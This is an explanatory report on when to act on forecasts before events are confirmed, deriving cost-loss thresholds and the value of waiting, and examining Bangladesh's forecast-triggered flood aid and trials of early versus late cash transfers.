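# When AI agents should act on predictions before events are confirmed

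## What it takes to justify acting on a forecast

Anticipatory action means acting on a forecast before anyone knows whether the event will happen. Governments evacuate coasts ahead of hurricanes, and aid agencies release money ahead of floods. AI agents, programs that pursue a task by taking their own actions, such as sending messages, spending money or changing files, now face the same decision. An agent that acts on a forecast gains time, but it may also spend effort on an event that never happens, wrongly harm someone, or change the outcome it predicted.

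Rime ice forms when supercooled droplets freeze on contact with a cold surface, and it can bring down a transmission line. For example, a forecast gives a 30% chance of rime ice on a mountain line in the next 24 hours, and the electricity company can send a de-icing crew now or wait until a sensor confirms the ice. In *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid*, Bodnar, Rousseau-Rizzi and colleagues (2025) worked through this decision for Hydro-Québec, the Canadian province's utility, using an AI weather model they had adapted to its sensors. In their illustrative figures, a crew costs $50,000, ice on an unattended line costs $400,000, and a crew sent in time prevents 60% of that loss. At a 30% chance of ice, the expected cost is $98,000 if the company sends the crew ($50,000 plus 30% of the remaining $160,000) and $120,000 if it waits. At 10%, the expected cost is $66,000 if it sends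 the crew and $40,000 if it waits. Sending the crew has the lower expected cost when the chance of ice is above 20.8%.

In November 2024, rime ice brought down a power line from Quebec's Romaine hydroelectric centre. Bodnar and colleagues tested their model on that period, which they had excluded from its training data. At one station, the model gave high probabilities of icing by 16 November, two days before the longest spell began. At another station 11 km away, where icing was brief, the probabilities stayed mostly low.

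### Four outcomes and a threshold

A decision-maker either acts on a forecast or does not, and the event either comes or does not. Meteorologists call the four possible outcomes hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections. In *Forecast-based financing*, Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015) proposed releasing aid money automatically when a forecast reaches a set level, and assigned a cost to each outcome. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss if the event comes and nobody has prepared, and D the extra cost of acting in vain, such as returning supplies to the warehouse. Their table leaves out how well the action works, a simplification they acknowledge, so the version below adds e, the share of L that action prevents.

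| | The event comes | The event does not come |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the forecast | Worthy action: C + (1 − e)L | Acting in vain: C + D |
| Do not act | Failure to act: L | Worthy inaction: 0 |

In 1995 about 200,000 people in the Netherlands left their homes for fear that the dykes would fail, but the dykes held. That evacuation belongs in the top right cell. It could still have been the right decision, depending on the probability of a breach at the time and the losses in the other cells.

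Suppose the forecast gives the event a probability p. Doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting costs C in every case, plus the part of the loss that action cannot prevent, p(1 − e)L, plus the extra cost of a false alarm, (1 − p)D. Acting is therefore cheaper when

pL > C + p(1 − e)L + (1 − p)D.

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves peL > C + (1 − p)D, and collecting the terms in p gives the threshold, the probability above which action pays:

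p > (C + D) / (eL + D).

When D is zero, this is Bodnar and colleagues' rule, the cost of acting divided by the avoidable loss. If acting also prevents the whole loss, the rule simplifies to C/L, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits to Thompson's 1952 work.

For example, two cases might involve the same event and forecast, with C = 10, L = 100 and e = 0.6, and differ only in D. If a false alarm does little extra harm, say D = 5, the threshold is 15/65, or about 0.23. If a false alarm harms an innocent person, and D = 200, the threshold is 210/260, or about 0.81.

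The action is never worth taking when C exceeds eL, because the threshold is then above 1. If C is less than eL, the threshold stays below 1 for any finite D, so the formula always permits harming someone at some level of confidence short of certainty. Anyone who thinks that certain actions require proof has to add that as a separate rule. The person harmed by a false alarm is often not the person whom a correct alarm protects, so expressing D and L in the same unit involves a moral judgement about how to weigh one person's interests against the other's. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues concede that some consequences can't be expressed in economic terms, and they want the people who carry out the action to find the trade-off acceptable in qualitative terms as well.

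A low threshold brings frequent false alarms, which are hard to accept in practice. In a pilot of rainfall alerts in England and Wales, flooding followed 9 of 36 advisories (25%) in the study areas. With D = 5, acting on every advisory would have been slightly worthwhile, even though three in four actions would have been in vain. But according to Coughlan de Perez and colleagues, emergency responders would do no more than raise awareness if fewer than 70% of alerts proved correct. With C, L and e as above, a threshold of 0.7 implies a D of about 107, more than the entire loss from a flood that nobody prepared for. Perhaps the responders really did consider false alarms that harmful, but they may also have given too little weight to missed floods.

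The trade-off between missed events and false alarms is even worse for hurricanes. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, which models storm motion from historical tracks, finds that officials who accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a strike must accept that at least 76% of evacuations will be false alarms, and more than 90% in some places.

The threshold is also meant to work on average, so a sound one can seem wrong over a few cases. If each event has a probability of 0.25, five independent actions will all be in vain almost one time in four. In *Playing the long game*, MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd (2021) simulated this for seasonal forecasts, which allow one decision a year. They ran a thousand hundred-year sequences of hazards, each with a thousand possible sequences of warnings. They concluded that more than a decade could plausibly pass before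 users could be reasonably sure they had gained anything, even from a system that is beneficial in the long run.

The threshold differs between decision-makers because C, L, e and D do. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) applies this to farmers waiting for the rains. If a forecaster reduces a probability to the message that no onset is expected within two weeks, some of those farmers lose information they need. Similarly, an AI agent whose forecasting component passes on only a yes or a no could not apply one threshold to an inexpensive action and another to a harmful one.

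### The value of waiting

Passing the threshold shows only that acting now is better than never acting. The decision-maker can usually also wait for confirmation and act then, though with less effect.

Let p = 0.4 and D = 5, so that the forecast is well above the threshold of 0.23. Compared with doing nothing, acting now is worth peL − C − (1 − p)D, which is 24 − 10 − 3 = 11. Suppose that delay lowers the share of the loss that action can prevent from 0.6 to 0.4. An agent that waits acts only in the 40% of cases in which the event comes, so it never incurs D. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × (40 − 10) = 12, slightly more than acting now. If the action can be undone at no cost, so that D = 0, acting now is worth 24 − 10 = 14, which is more than waiting.

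Write e′ for the lower effectiveness after the delay. Waiting gives up p(e − e′)L in prevented loss and saves (1 − p)(C + D), the whole expense of acting in vain. In the example it gives up 8 and saves 9. Setting the two equal yields a stricter threshold for acting now:

p > (C + D) / (C + D + (e − e′)L).

With D = 5 this comes to 0.43, nearly double the earlier figure. It is 0.33 with D = 0 and 0.91 with D = 200. The formula assumes that confirmation is free and certain, and that late action is still worth taking. If late action is useless, as when a farmer covers plants that frost has already killed, waiting has no value and the original threshold applies.

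Economists call the gain from delay quasi-option value. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Henry in the same year. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a government that can irreversibly clear a forest for farming today, or keep it for now and decide later. The government knows what the farmland would yield but not yet what the forest is worth. In the chapter's numbers, keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be poor, while clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. A government that waits can therefore keep a valuable forest for 320 or clear a poor one for 140, whereas one that commits itself today has to follow the same course in both cases.

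Strictly, the quasi-option value is how much more waiting is worth than the better of the two commitments, acting now or never acting. In the example above, that is 12 − 11 = 1. The quasi-option value grows with the harm a mistaken action would do. With D = 200, acting now at p = 0.4 would be worth −106, so the better commitment is never to act, which is worth 0, and the quasi-option value is the full 12.

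Delay has value only if the decision-maker can learn something in the meantime, so ignorance that nobody can resolve is no reason to wait, according to the OECD chapter. The chapter also uses global warming to show that waiting can do permanent damage, since acting has costs that nobody can recover but waiting allows warming that nobody can reverse. Pointing to irreversibility therefore does little to settle whether to act or wait. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, objects that the concept is poorly defined, because time runs one way and every loss is in some sense irreversible. The arithmetic above avoids this problem by treating reversibility as a matter of degree. If undoing an action also recovers whatever was lost by taking it, D is −10, the threshold against doing nothing falls to zero, and acting on even a very unlikely forecast does no harm.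 For an AI agent, drafting a message comes close to this, but sending it does not.

Often, waiting brings a better forecast, but confirmation comes too late to be useful. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, modelled officials who know that forecasts improve as a storm approaches and who plan for the next forecast instead of applying the static rule afresh to each one. In examples for Norfolk and Galveston, the gain was modest, at up to 8% of expected cost. Preparing faster also helps, because officials can then decide later, with a better forecast. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, found that for decisions some regions must make 48 to 72 hours ahead, each six-hour cut in required lead time can lower the false alarm rate by more than 10%.

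Splitting the action into stages also keeps options open. The scheme of Bodnar and colleagues puts crews on watch when the chance of ice reaches roughly 15%, about 70% of the dispatch threshold. It dispatches them only after two successive forecasts, six hours apart, have exceeded that threshold. To avoid switching the alert on and off repeatedly, it keeps the alert on until the probability has dropped well below the level that started it.

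### Why the probability has to be calibrated

The analysis so far assumes that the forecast is calibrated, meaning that events given a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time. If they actually happen 20% of the time, an agent that expects to gain 11 by acting now will lose 2 on average. If all its forecasts are twice too high, an agent with a threshold of 0.23 will act on events whose true probability is as low as about 0.12, so the threshold no longer balances the gains and losses it was chosen to balance.

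*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, drawing on a validation study of two million British patients. One model was well calibrated and the other overestimated risk. They were about equally good at ranking patients by risk, scoring 0.771 and 0.776 respectively on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. At the customary treatment threshold of 20%, the calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the other selected 206. A test of ranking alone would have slightly favoured the model that overestimated risk. Models also lose calibration when they are used in a different population. One developed where a disease is common will tend to overestimate risk where it is rare.

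Calibration is not enough either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a forecaster who always gives the long-run average is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for telling one case from another. For example, rime ice formed in 8.7% of the 24-hour windows that Bodnar and colleagues tested. A forecast of 8.7% every day would pass any calibration check, but nobody would ever send a crew because of it.

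The forecast must also be calibrated for the event that the decision depends on. Bodnar and colleagues calculate the daily chance of ice from hourly chances, using a formula that treats the hours as independent. At their stations, ice formed in about 3.7% of hours. A forecast of 3.7% for every hour would be calibrated for hours, but the formula would convert it into a 59% chance for the day. That is nearly seven times the true frequency, because icy hours cluster together. A model that can tell icy days from clear ones will do much better, but measuring how much better requires comparing its daily forecasts with what happened.

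Evidence on AI forecasters is mixed and seems to depend on what they are forecasting. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven large language models' football forecasts with the results and found no consistent bias, though the forecasts were miscalibrated in some probability ranges. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents were underconfident, with their top picks winning more often than their stated probabilities implied. Favourites also did better than their odds at this tournament, so the tournament may explain some of the underconfidence. Agents judging their own work were overconfident in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), where their stated confidence exceeded their actual success rate under all three methods of eliciting it. Their scores were still useful for ranking, but had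 to be corrected against results before they could be used as probabilities.

An agent deciding whether to act early needs to estimate both how likely the event is (p) and how likely its own action is to succeed (e). If it believes e is 0.6 when the true value is 0.3, it will use a threshold of 0.23 instead of the correct 0.43, however good its forecast of the event. Such errors do more harm when the agent is able to do more. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) notes that each additional tool widens the set of actions that can follow from a bad forecast.

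For these reasons, some researchers now test forecasts by the decisions they lead to. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared a conventional weather model with an AI one on simulated decisions, such as whether a farmer should protect plants against frost. They measured how much the decisions cost and how closely that matched the cost expected from the forecast. Better scores on the usual measures of forecast quality did not reliably lead to better decisions, and the ranking of the two models could change between tasks that looked alike. Similarly, the World Cup agents mostly picked the same winners, but their returns on bets ranged from a loss of 18.1% to a gain of 10.3%, depending on how much they staked and at what odds.

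### When the forecast changes the outcome or the record

Sending a de-icing crew does not change the weather, and Hydro-Québec's sensors record ice whether or not a crew goes out. The company can therefore compare every forecast with what happened. Many forecasts about people lack one or both of these advantages, and bank lending illustrates both problems.

A bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to illustrate outcome feedback, in which a prediction, or the action taken on it, affects whether the event occurs. If the borrower defaults, the forecast looks correct, although the same person might have repaid at the ordinary rate. The bank has no single probability p to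 compare with a threshold, because the probability depends on what the bank does. Outcome feedback can also make the predicted event less likely. When early action prevents the event, the record looks the same as if the action had been unnecessary, and telling the two cases apart requires an estimate of the counterfactual, what would have happened without the action.

If the bank refuses the loan, the applicant is no less able to repay, but the bank never finds out whether they would have. This is data feedback, in which the action determines which outcomes are recorded and therefore what the model learns from next. Pagan and colleagues give hiring as another example, because an employer learns only about the skills of the people it hires. In terms of the table, refusing is the early action and default is the event, and the bank cannot tell which refusals were worthy and which were in vain.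 Its records may show excellent calibration among the people it lent to, but they contain no evidence about the people it refused, and those are the cases in which it acted on the forecast.

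## How a flood forecast releases aid money in Bangladesh

Famine came to southern Somalia in 2011 after 11 months of early warnings, including a famine warning three months ahead. For several of those months, donors had covered only 47% of the main international appeal. Within two months of the famine declaration they had given more than the original request, but by then conditions were so much worse that the organisers nearly doubled it. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues recount this in their paper on forecast-based financing. They blame long arguments over strategy, donors' unease about paying for a disaster that was likely but not certain, and the fact that nobody had a duty to act on a warning.

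Officials also had personal reasons to wait. Those who act on a forecast are blamed for the waste if the disaster doesn't come, so many aid workers hesitate to act without certainty. In 1998, farmers in southern Africa planted less because forecasters expected El Niño to bring drought. The drought did not come, and the public backlash showed that many people had mistaken a higher chance of drought for a firm prediction.

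### Deciding before the forecast arrives

Coughlan de Perez and colleagues proposed settling these arguments in advance, when no disaster is approaching. Aid workers first match actions to forecasts by listing everything that might help. They then remove whatever they could not finish in the warning time and whatever is not worth the risk of doing in vain at that forecast's probability. A seasonal forecast is too vague to justify an evacuation, for example, but in 2008 the Red Cross office for West Africa used one to buy relief supplies early. When floods came, supplies were available in about two days instead of 40.

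The rainfall alerts in England and Wales had three levels, for a 10%, 20% and 40% chance of extreme rain. Many emergency responders said they needed more than two hours' notice for most actions, so a late alert leaves no time for the slower ones. Only 9 of the 36 advisories mentioned earlier, the lowest level of alert, were followed by flooding, so an advisory can justify only actions that do little harm if no flood comes.

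The fund that pays for these actions, the second part of the proposal, has to be large enough to cover false alarms too. In the previous section's illustrative figures, an action costs 10 and a false alarm adds 5. Acting on all 36 advisories would cost 360, and the 27 false alarms would add 135, for a total of 495. That is 55 for each of the nine floods, slightly less than the 60 that early action saves. A donor who budgeted 10 per flood would soon run out of money and might conclude that the scheme had failed.

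Finally, someone has to be obliged to act. In the English and Welsh pilot, 86% of the responders who received alerts called them useful, but only 59% reported doing anything after an advisory. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues therefore want each organisation to write down what action to take at each alert level, what it will cost and who is responsible for it. The responsible party then acts every time that alert comes. A rule like this, set in advance and activated by a forecast, is called a trigger.

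### The trigger of July 2020

The Bangladesh Red Crescent Society began developing flood triggers in 2015. In 2020, UN agencies joined it in a larger pilot on the Jamuna, as the Brahmaputra is called in Bangladesh. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) set aside $5.34 million for the pilot. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020) sets out the full plan, which had two stages, both tied to the river at the Bahadurabad gauging station.

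| | Readiness | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast used | GloFAS, a global river model, 10 days ahead | Bangladesh's national flood forecasting centre, 5 days ahead |
| Condition | More than 50% chance that the flow passes 100,000 cubic metres a second, a one-in-five-year level, over three days | Forecast water level above 20.35 m, which is 0.85 m above the official danger mark of 19.5 m |
| Date reached | 4 July 2020 | 11 July 2020 |
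| What agencies could then do | Check household lists and payment accounts, move supplies out of warehouses | Send cash, distribute animal feed, storage drums and hygiene kits |

The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator approved the plan and its individual projects on 26 June, so CERF only had to send out letters it had already prepared. The readiness forecast arrived eight days later. *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021) describes it as a close call. GloFAS gave a 50% chance of passing the one-in-five-year flow, but the written rule required more than 50%, and the national five-day forecast showed the river falling. The monitoring team checked two more forecasts, which showed the river reaching its trigger level around 18 July, and declared readiness at 4 p.m. on a Saturday. CERF allocated the money within four hours, faster than it ever had before.

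During the following week, the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, telephoned poor households on existing lists and reached 38,000 of the 40,000, according to *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026). Callers asked people to confirm their name, location and mobile wallet number, but didn't tell them that a flood was coming. On 11 July the national centre forecast that the river would pass the activation mark on 15 July. The river passed it on 14 July, two days before the peak, and WFP made its first payments that day. By the end of the month WFP had sent 4,500 taka (about $53) to 23,434 households. It had planned to pay 55,500, but it had a contract with only one payment company, and many of the families it reached had no working account there.

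The designers started from a level of 1.0 m above the danger mark, which was the one-in-ten-year flood in 55 years of records. It was also roughly the level at which water came over the floors of houses in a village survey, and people told the surveyors that they leave home at that point. Because the five-day forecast was wrong by 15 to 30 cm on average, the designers lowered the threshold by 15 cm, to 0.85 m. They couldn't require a 40% or a 60% chance of the one-metre flood, because the national centre forecasts a single water level with no probability attached. Lowering the threshold was a cruder way to do something similar, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed floods.

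Applying the rule also took some judgement. Hassan reports that the team wanted the river to stay above the mark for three days, which a five-day forecast can't show if the crossing is four days away, so the team also consulted longer forecasts. An earlier wave had passed the mark on 29 June for 39 hours, which was too short to count. The one-in-ten-year flood is also more common than its name suggests, since the river exceeded the 0.85 m mark in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020. Slides from the Financial Protection Forum (2025) give a stricter readiness condition, a one-in-ten-year flow, but the same activation mark.

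### Why preparation can start on weaker evidence

If the river had not reached the activation condition by 31 October 2020, agencies would have returned any unspent money. After a false alarm at the readiness stage, they would therefore have lost only what they had spent on phone calls, staff time and transport. That can be a small part of the budget. In 2024, the Red Crescent prepared to pay 4,200 households under its own flood protocol but did not pay them. It spent 10,963 Swiss francs from a cash budget of 217,828, or about 5%, according to the *Early Action Protocol Activation Report* (2025) from IFRC, the international federation of Red Cross societies.

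Hassan applied the 2020 rules to the river's history since 1987. The readiness condition would have been met five times, and activation would have followed twice. If each readiness stage costs 5% of a payout, the five stages would have added about an eighth to the cost of each of the two payouts. Paying everyone at the readiness stage would have meant five payouts, when only two floods rose above the mark.

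Agencies that have already checked their lists and moved their supplies also lose little effectiveness by waiting for the five-day forecast. Without those preparations, a five-day forecast may come too late to use. In the 2020 pilot, the Red Crescent planned to pay 6,000 families through the post office, partly to reach people without mobile accounts. It could not have paid them this way without the ten-day warning. For the other agencies, activation alone would still have released the money, but the planners expected some supplies to arrive after the flood in that case.

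Bank transfers were too slow for either stage in 2020, so the agencies advanced the money themselves. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, addresses this delay in a later plan for cyclones, the *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025). CERF sends agencies the full amount at the readiness stage, three to five days before landfall, while the evidence is still weak. The agencies may spend it only on preparation until stronger evidence meets the second trigger. They can then spend the rest, which is most of the money, without further approval.

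### Sixteen minutes in 2024

Alhassan's *Working against the clock* reports that on 4 July 2024, CERF allocated $6.2 million within 16 minutes of the flood alerts. Partners added $2.3 million. According to WFP's *Anticipatory Action Activation*, WFP began sending cash 12 hours after the activation and paid 5,000 taka (about $43) to each of 89,560 households, or roughly 447,800 people. Reported totals differ slightly, with Alhassan giving about 430,000 people for all the organisations together and Financial Protection Forum's *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (2025) giving 478,140.

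The fund could release money quickly because people had decided months before which floods would qualify, how much to give, and for whom. People still did most of the remaining work. Under the 2020 plan, a team led by the Red Crescent logged the forecasts twice a day, confirmed by email and WhatsApp that a trigger had been reached, and circulated a map of the places likely to flood. In 2024, WFP staff selected households from the government's social protection databases and checked their details before paying them. Volunteers, local radio and television passed on warnings to about two million people.

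Some villages flooded before the aid money was released. WFP says the activation came four days before the flood, but OCHA's *In Bangladesh, CERF helped people prepare for the worst* (2024) reports that the river rose above the danger line in the first week of July and inundated entire villages, which set off the triggers. One gauge represents a long river and a wide flood plain, and low-lying villages can flood well before the water at the gauge reaches the level that the designers chose for severe floods.

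### A fixed rule or a committee

The Red Crescent decided differently that month, using the same gauge and the same 0.85 m mark. Its activation committee met on 9 July 2024 and agreed that the conditions for readiness were "sufficiently met" (IFRC, *Early Action Protocol Activation*, 2024). Over 12 and 13 July, volunteers collected details from about 5,800 households. On 14 July the forecast showed the river falling, perhaps below the danger level, and the committee decided against the second stage. It left open the option of paying if the river reached the threshold by October. The river did not, and no household received cash under the protocol. Volunteers had, however, warned about 28,000 people.

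The decisions differed partly because CERF had released its money on the forecasts of 4 July, while the committee was looking at those of 14 July. The committee's rule also required the water to stay above the mark for three days. The condition had not been met, so the committee followed its protocol when it refused to pay. It used discretion in smaller matters, such as extending the operation from two months to three because the flood was developing slowly.

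Aid organisations disagree about how much of this to leave to people. Anticipation Hub, a platform for organisations working on early action, notes that some use fixed thresholds, others rely on risk analysis and expert judgement, and some combine the two. A committee can weigh several forecasts and may notice that a gauge is broken or a road has washed away. It can also use up the available days in discussion, as donors did over Somalia. Anticipation Hub's *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability* argues that a trigger makes action the default. The payment goes ahead unless someone with doubts stops it, so those who want to pay don't have to win over a committee first. The trigger also protects staff from blame for a false alarm, because they followed a rule that their organisation and its donors had accepted.

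In practice, the two approaches differ less than their descriptions suggest. The supposedly automatic trigger of 2020 depended on a team that compared several forecasts on a Saturday afternoon, and the committee of 2024 applied a numerical criterion. The UN's advantage was that the funding needed no further approval once the team had confirmed the trigger.

Fixed rules don't guarantee early action. On 28 April 2026, a working group confirmed that the trigger for flash floods had been reached at Moulavibazar, in north-eastern Bangladesh. WFP reports that by then the river had passed its danger level there and the fields were under water. The cyclone plan provides for late action through an observational trigger, which lets agencies spend the whole sum after landfall if a storm stays below the forecast thresholds but still does severe damage.

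### Stopping after activation

Red Cross protocols can include a rule for stopping. Anticipation Hub's *Getting ahead of Tropical Cyclone Gezani in Madagascar* describes the rule for cyclones there. Between 24 and 48 hours before the expected landfall, staff check the forecast again. If the storm has changed course significantly, they can halt the distribution and return the goods to the warehouse, but only if they have not yet mobilised the communities. Once people know that help is coming, the Red Cross goes ahead whatever the forecast, to avoid social tension.

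The action therefore becomes hard to reverse once families are told about it, before they receive anything. The tents and tools still on the lorry could go back at little cost. But families who expect them may have made plans, and an organisation that breaks its promise will find it harder to get people to listen next time. In the previous section's terms, telling families raises D, the extra cost of a false alarm. Mobile cash can't be recalled once it is paid, because an agency can hardly ask poor families to send it back. In 2020, WFP's callers told families only that they might be eligible for a payment in future, which left WFP freer to stop.

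Fiji's Red Cross begins early actions after a five-day forecast of a category 4 or 5 cyclone within 250 km of the country, but moves relief supplies only if the forecast still holds at 72 hours, according to The Fiji Times' *Forecast to action*. Bangladesh's two stages are similar in that work pauses unless a second forecast confirms the first. Both systems differ from Madagascar's, where work continues unless somebody stops it.

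The difference matters most when information doesn't arrive. The planners of the 2020 pilot worried that they might be unable to reach the national centre's data and website at the height of the flood season, which could delay activation. A system that waits for confirmation would do nothing, possibly during the worst flood in years, while one that needs a reason to stop would continue even if the storm had turned away. Waiting seems the better default for a payment that nobody can recover, and continuing seems better for goods that can go back to a warehouse, provided that staff have not yet promised them to anyone.

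### Where AI forecasts fit

Anyone who replaces GloFAS in the Bangladesh trigger with an AI flood forecast, such as Google's, has to run the new forecast over past floods and reset the thresholds, even if it is more accurate. In the trigger's GloFAS calculations, a flow of 100,000 cubic metres a second is a one-in-five-year event. In Hassan's table of river levels for the same station, a slightly smaller flow, 98,600, occurs about once in 50 years. If a better model reproduced the measured flows and the threshold stayed the same, the readiness stage would almost never begin. The 0.85 m mark has a similar weakness because it allows for the errors of one particular model.

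Forecasts four and five days ahead could be much better. In 2020 the national centre's forecasts were accurate to within 15 cm up to three days ahead. Beyond that they were 30 to 40 cm too low and predicted the flood's arrival too late. The centre's forecasters still entered some of the model's inputs by hand, using their own judgement. Hassan expected that combining the national model with GloFAS and correcting its known errors would make forecasts usable five to seven days ahead. An AI model that achieved the same would give agencies up to two more days. If it also produced probabilities, agencies could set one threshold for delivering animal feed and a higher one for cash.

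Faster payment has gained about as much time. The time between activation and the first cash payment fell from three days in 2020 to 12 hours in 2024, and WFP now has 500,000 households registered in advance for mobile payment. Agencies can use the time saved to wait for a better forecast, as in Regnier's work on hurricanes. In 2024, Red Crescent volunteers had to collect household details when the flood was already on its way, so the organization plans to build its register before the flood season.

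Cyclones leave less room for this, because much of the work can't begin until forecasters know roughly where the storm will land. In Madagascar, the short time between the confirmed forecast for Cyclone Gezani and its expected landfall limited what the Red Cross could do. If an AI model's four-day storm forecasts were as accurate as today's three-day forecasts, Fiji's Red Cross could confirm at 96 hours instead of 72, gaining a day without more false alarms. It could also keep confirming at 72 hours and have fewer false alarms. How to divide the gain would depend on whether its volunteers have a greater need for time or public trust.

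### How much money waits for a forecast

On 12 November 2026, six UN agencies launched a joint Disaster Risk Financing Platform at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya. It aims to secure access to more than $3 billion by 2030 to protect 75 million people. *UN launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform at COP31* (2026), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), reports that pre-arranged finance makes up less than 2% of global humanitarian funding. Pre-arranged finance can include insurance that pays after a disaster, so the share that reaches people beforehand is presumably smaller.

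The World Food Programme (WFP) is the UN's largest user of finance arranged before disasters strike. In 2026 it helped secure nearly $211 million to protect up to 9.6 million people in more than 50 countries, according to Global Issues' *New platform aims to get money moving before disaster strikes* (2026). In Bangladesh, aid organisations have set aside more than $20 million for 26 plans that cover cyclones, floods, heatwaves, cold waves and landslides (UN Bangladesh, 2026).

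In most years, much of this money goes unspent. The Red Cross federation introduced simplified protocols in 2022. By June 2025 it had approved 21, and five had been activated, according to IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025). The fund can also run short when several triggers are reached in the same season. CERF limited that risk in the 2020 pilot by guaranteeing Bangladesh only one automatic payout in two years. Under the new platform, two of the agencies have taken out insurance for their early-action programmes so that money will still be available in a year when several disasters happen at once.

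## What early aid achieved, and what happens when the trigger is wrong

Paying families before a flood is worth the risk of false alarms only if they do better with early money than with no money, or than with the same money later. In July 2020, WFP accidentally made it possible to compare early money with no money. It had hired only one payment company, bKash, which sent nothing to listed families whose bKash accounts were missing, blocked or dormant. Pople and colleagues compared these families with the ones WFP paid.

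### Families with and without a working account

The survey sampled 6,803 of the 23,434 paid households and 2,235 unpaid ones from the same lists and areas. Surveyors telephoned them 10 to 12 weeks after the payments, before the usual relief would have arrived. In 2019, cash from CERF reached families 100 days after the flood peaked.

| | Unpaid families | Difference for paid families |
|---|---|---|
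| Children ate three meals on the day before the survey | 80% | +4 points |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | +0.4 |
| Took any action before the flood peaked | 53% | +6 points |
| Moved family members to safety | 30% | +3 points |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | +4 points |
| Lost goats, sheep or pigs | 31% | −3 points |

Most of these effects are small. The paper reports them mainly as relative changes. For example, paid families were 23% more likely to move their livestock, a difference of about four families in every hundred. Adults' diets did not clearly improve. The largest effect relies on families' memories of the July flood. When surveyors asked a smaller sample about it in December 2020, 29% of unpaid families recalled an adult going a whole day without food. Paid families were 62% less likely to report this.

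The money may have helped by letting families buy food and pay for transport before the water rose. Families may also have taken its arrival as a sign that a serious flood was coming, although WFP's callers had not mentioned one. Only 60% of unpaid families said they had received any early warning. Pople and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. If the payment worked mostly as a warning, a text message could have achieved some of the same effect for almost nothing.

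Working accounts were not assigned at random. Paid respondents had slightly more schooling, and the researchers had no data on income or wealth before the flood. bKash deactivates accounts after six months without use, so a dormant account could indicate a poorer family. But 47% of unpaid and 48% of paid respondents had used some mobile wallet in the previous six months. When Pople and colleagues looked only at respondents with no schooling, the gains in children's meals and life satisfaction stayed about the same. The effects on preparation and lost assets were no longer statistically significant, perhaps only because the sample had halved.

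A larger limitation is that the study compares early cash with no cash, so it doesn't show how well the same 4,500 taka would have worked in August. Paid families prepared more, and money that arrives after a flood can't pay for preparation. Pople and colleagues reasonably infer from this that timing mattered, but the evidence is indirect.

### The same money, early or late

*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of timing by randomly assigning villages to receive equal sums from WFP either within days of a flood trigger or weeks later. The trial covered 138 villages in Nepal, where each family received 15,000 rupees (about $115) in 2022, and 300 in Bangladesh, where each family received 5,000 taka in 2024.

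In Nepal, the river met the trigger on 8 October and peaked on 9 October. The early payments began on 11 October, two days after the peak, but more than 90% of families had their money within two weeks. The other villages waited until late November for theirs, so the Nepalese half of the trial compares fast relief with slow relief.

In Bangladesh, payments began on 4 July, two days before the peak. A second group of villages received its money in early August and a third on 6 September. The paper gives two dates for the trigger, 4 July in one passage and 18 June in another. The July date fits CERF's release of funds that day, described in the previous section. If the June date were right, the first families would have waited 16 days for money that was meant to arrive quickly.

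The table shows how far the early group was ahead of the group paid next, with both countries combined. The food score runs from 0 to 112 and averaged about 47. The coping index measures how much families rely on steps such as eating less. The last two rows are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

| | Before the late payment | After the late payment | Final survey |
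|---|---|---|---|
| Food score | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Coping index (lower is better) | −1.1 | +0.1 | −0.9 (Bangladesh only) |
| Anxiety and depression (lower is better) | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Life satisfaction | +0.18 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The early gains are modest. The food score rose by 2.4%, which narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and the coping index fell by 6.8%. Families in Bangladesh also borrowed about $9 less and saved $3 more. The gain in life satisfaction there was 0.20, but some of that apparent gain could easily be chance, because the two groups still waiting for money differed from each other by 0.11 even though WFP had so far treated them identically.

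The early group was still 0.9 points ahead on food after the late group's money arrived. If early payment had only moved the benefit forward, the late group should have overtaken it by then. Allowing for the margin of error, the early group could have been at most about 0.4 points behind, which is less than the 1.1 points it had gained earlier. Christian and colleagues therefore have good grounds for calling the early benefit a net gain.

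The third group in Bangladesh allows a further check because it had still received nothing in August. Six weeks after their payment, the families paid in early July had a food score 2.2 points higher than this group. By the final survey, almost all differences had disappeared. The exception was the coping index in Bangladesh, where the early group did better than the families paid in August but no better than those paid in September, so early payment is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers found no lasting effect on assets, farming or migration.

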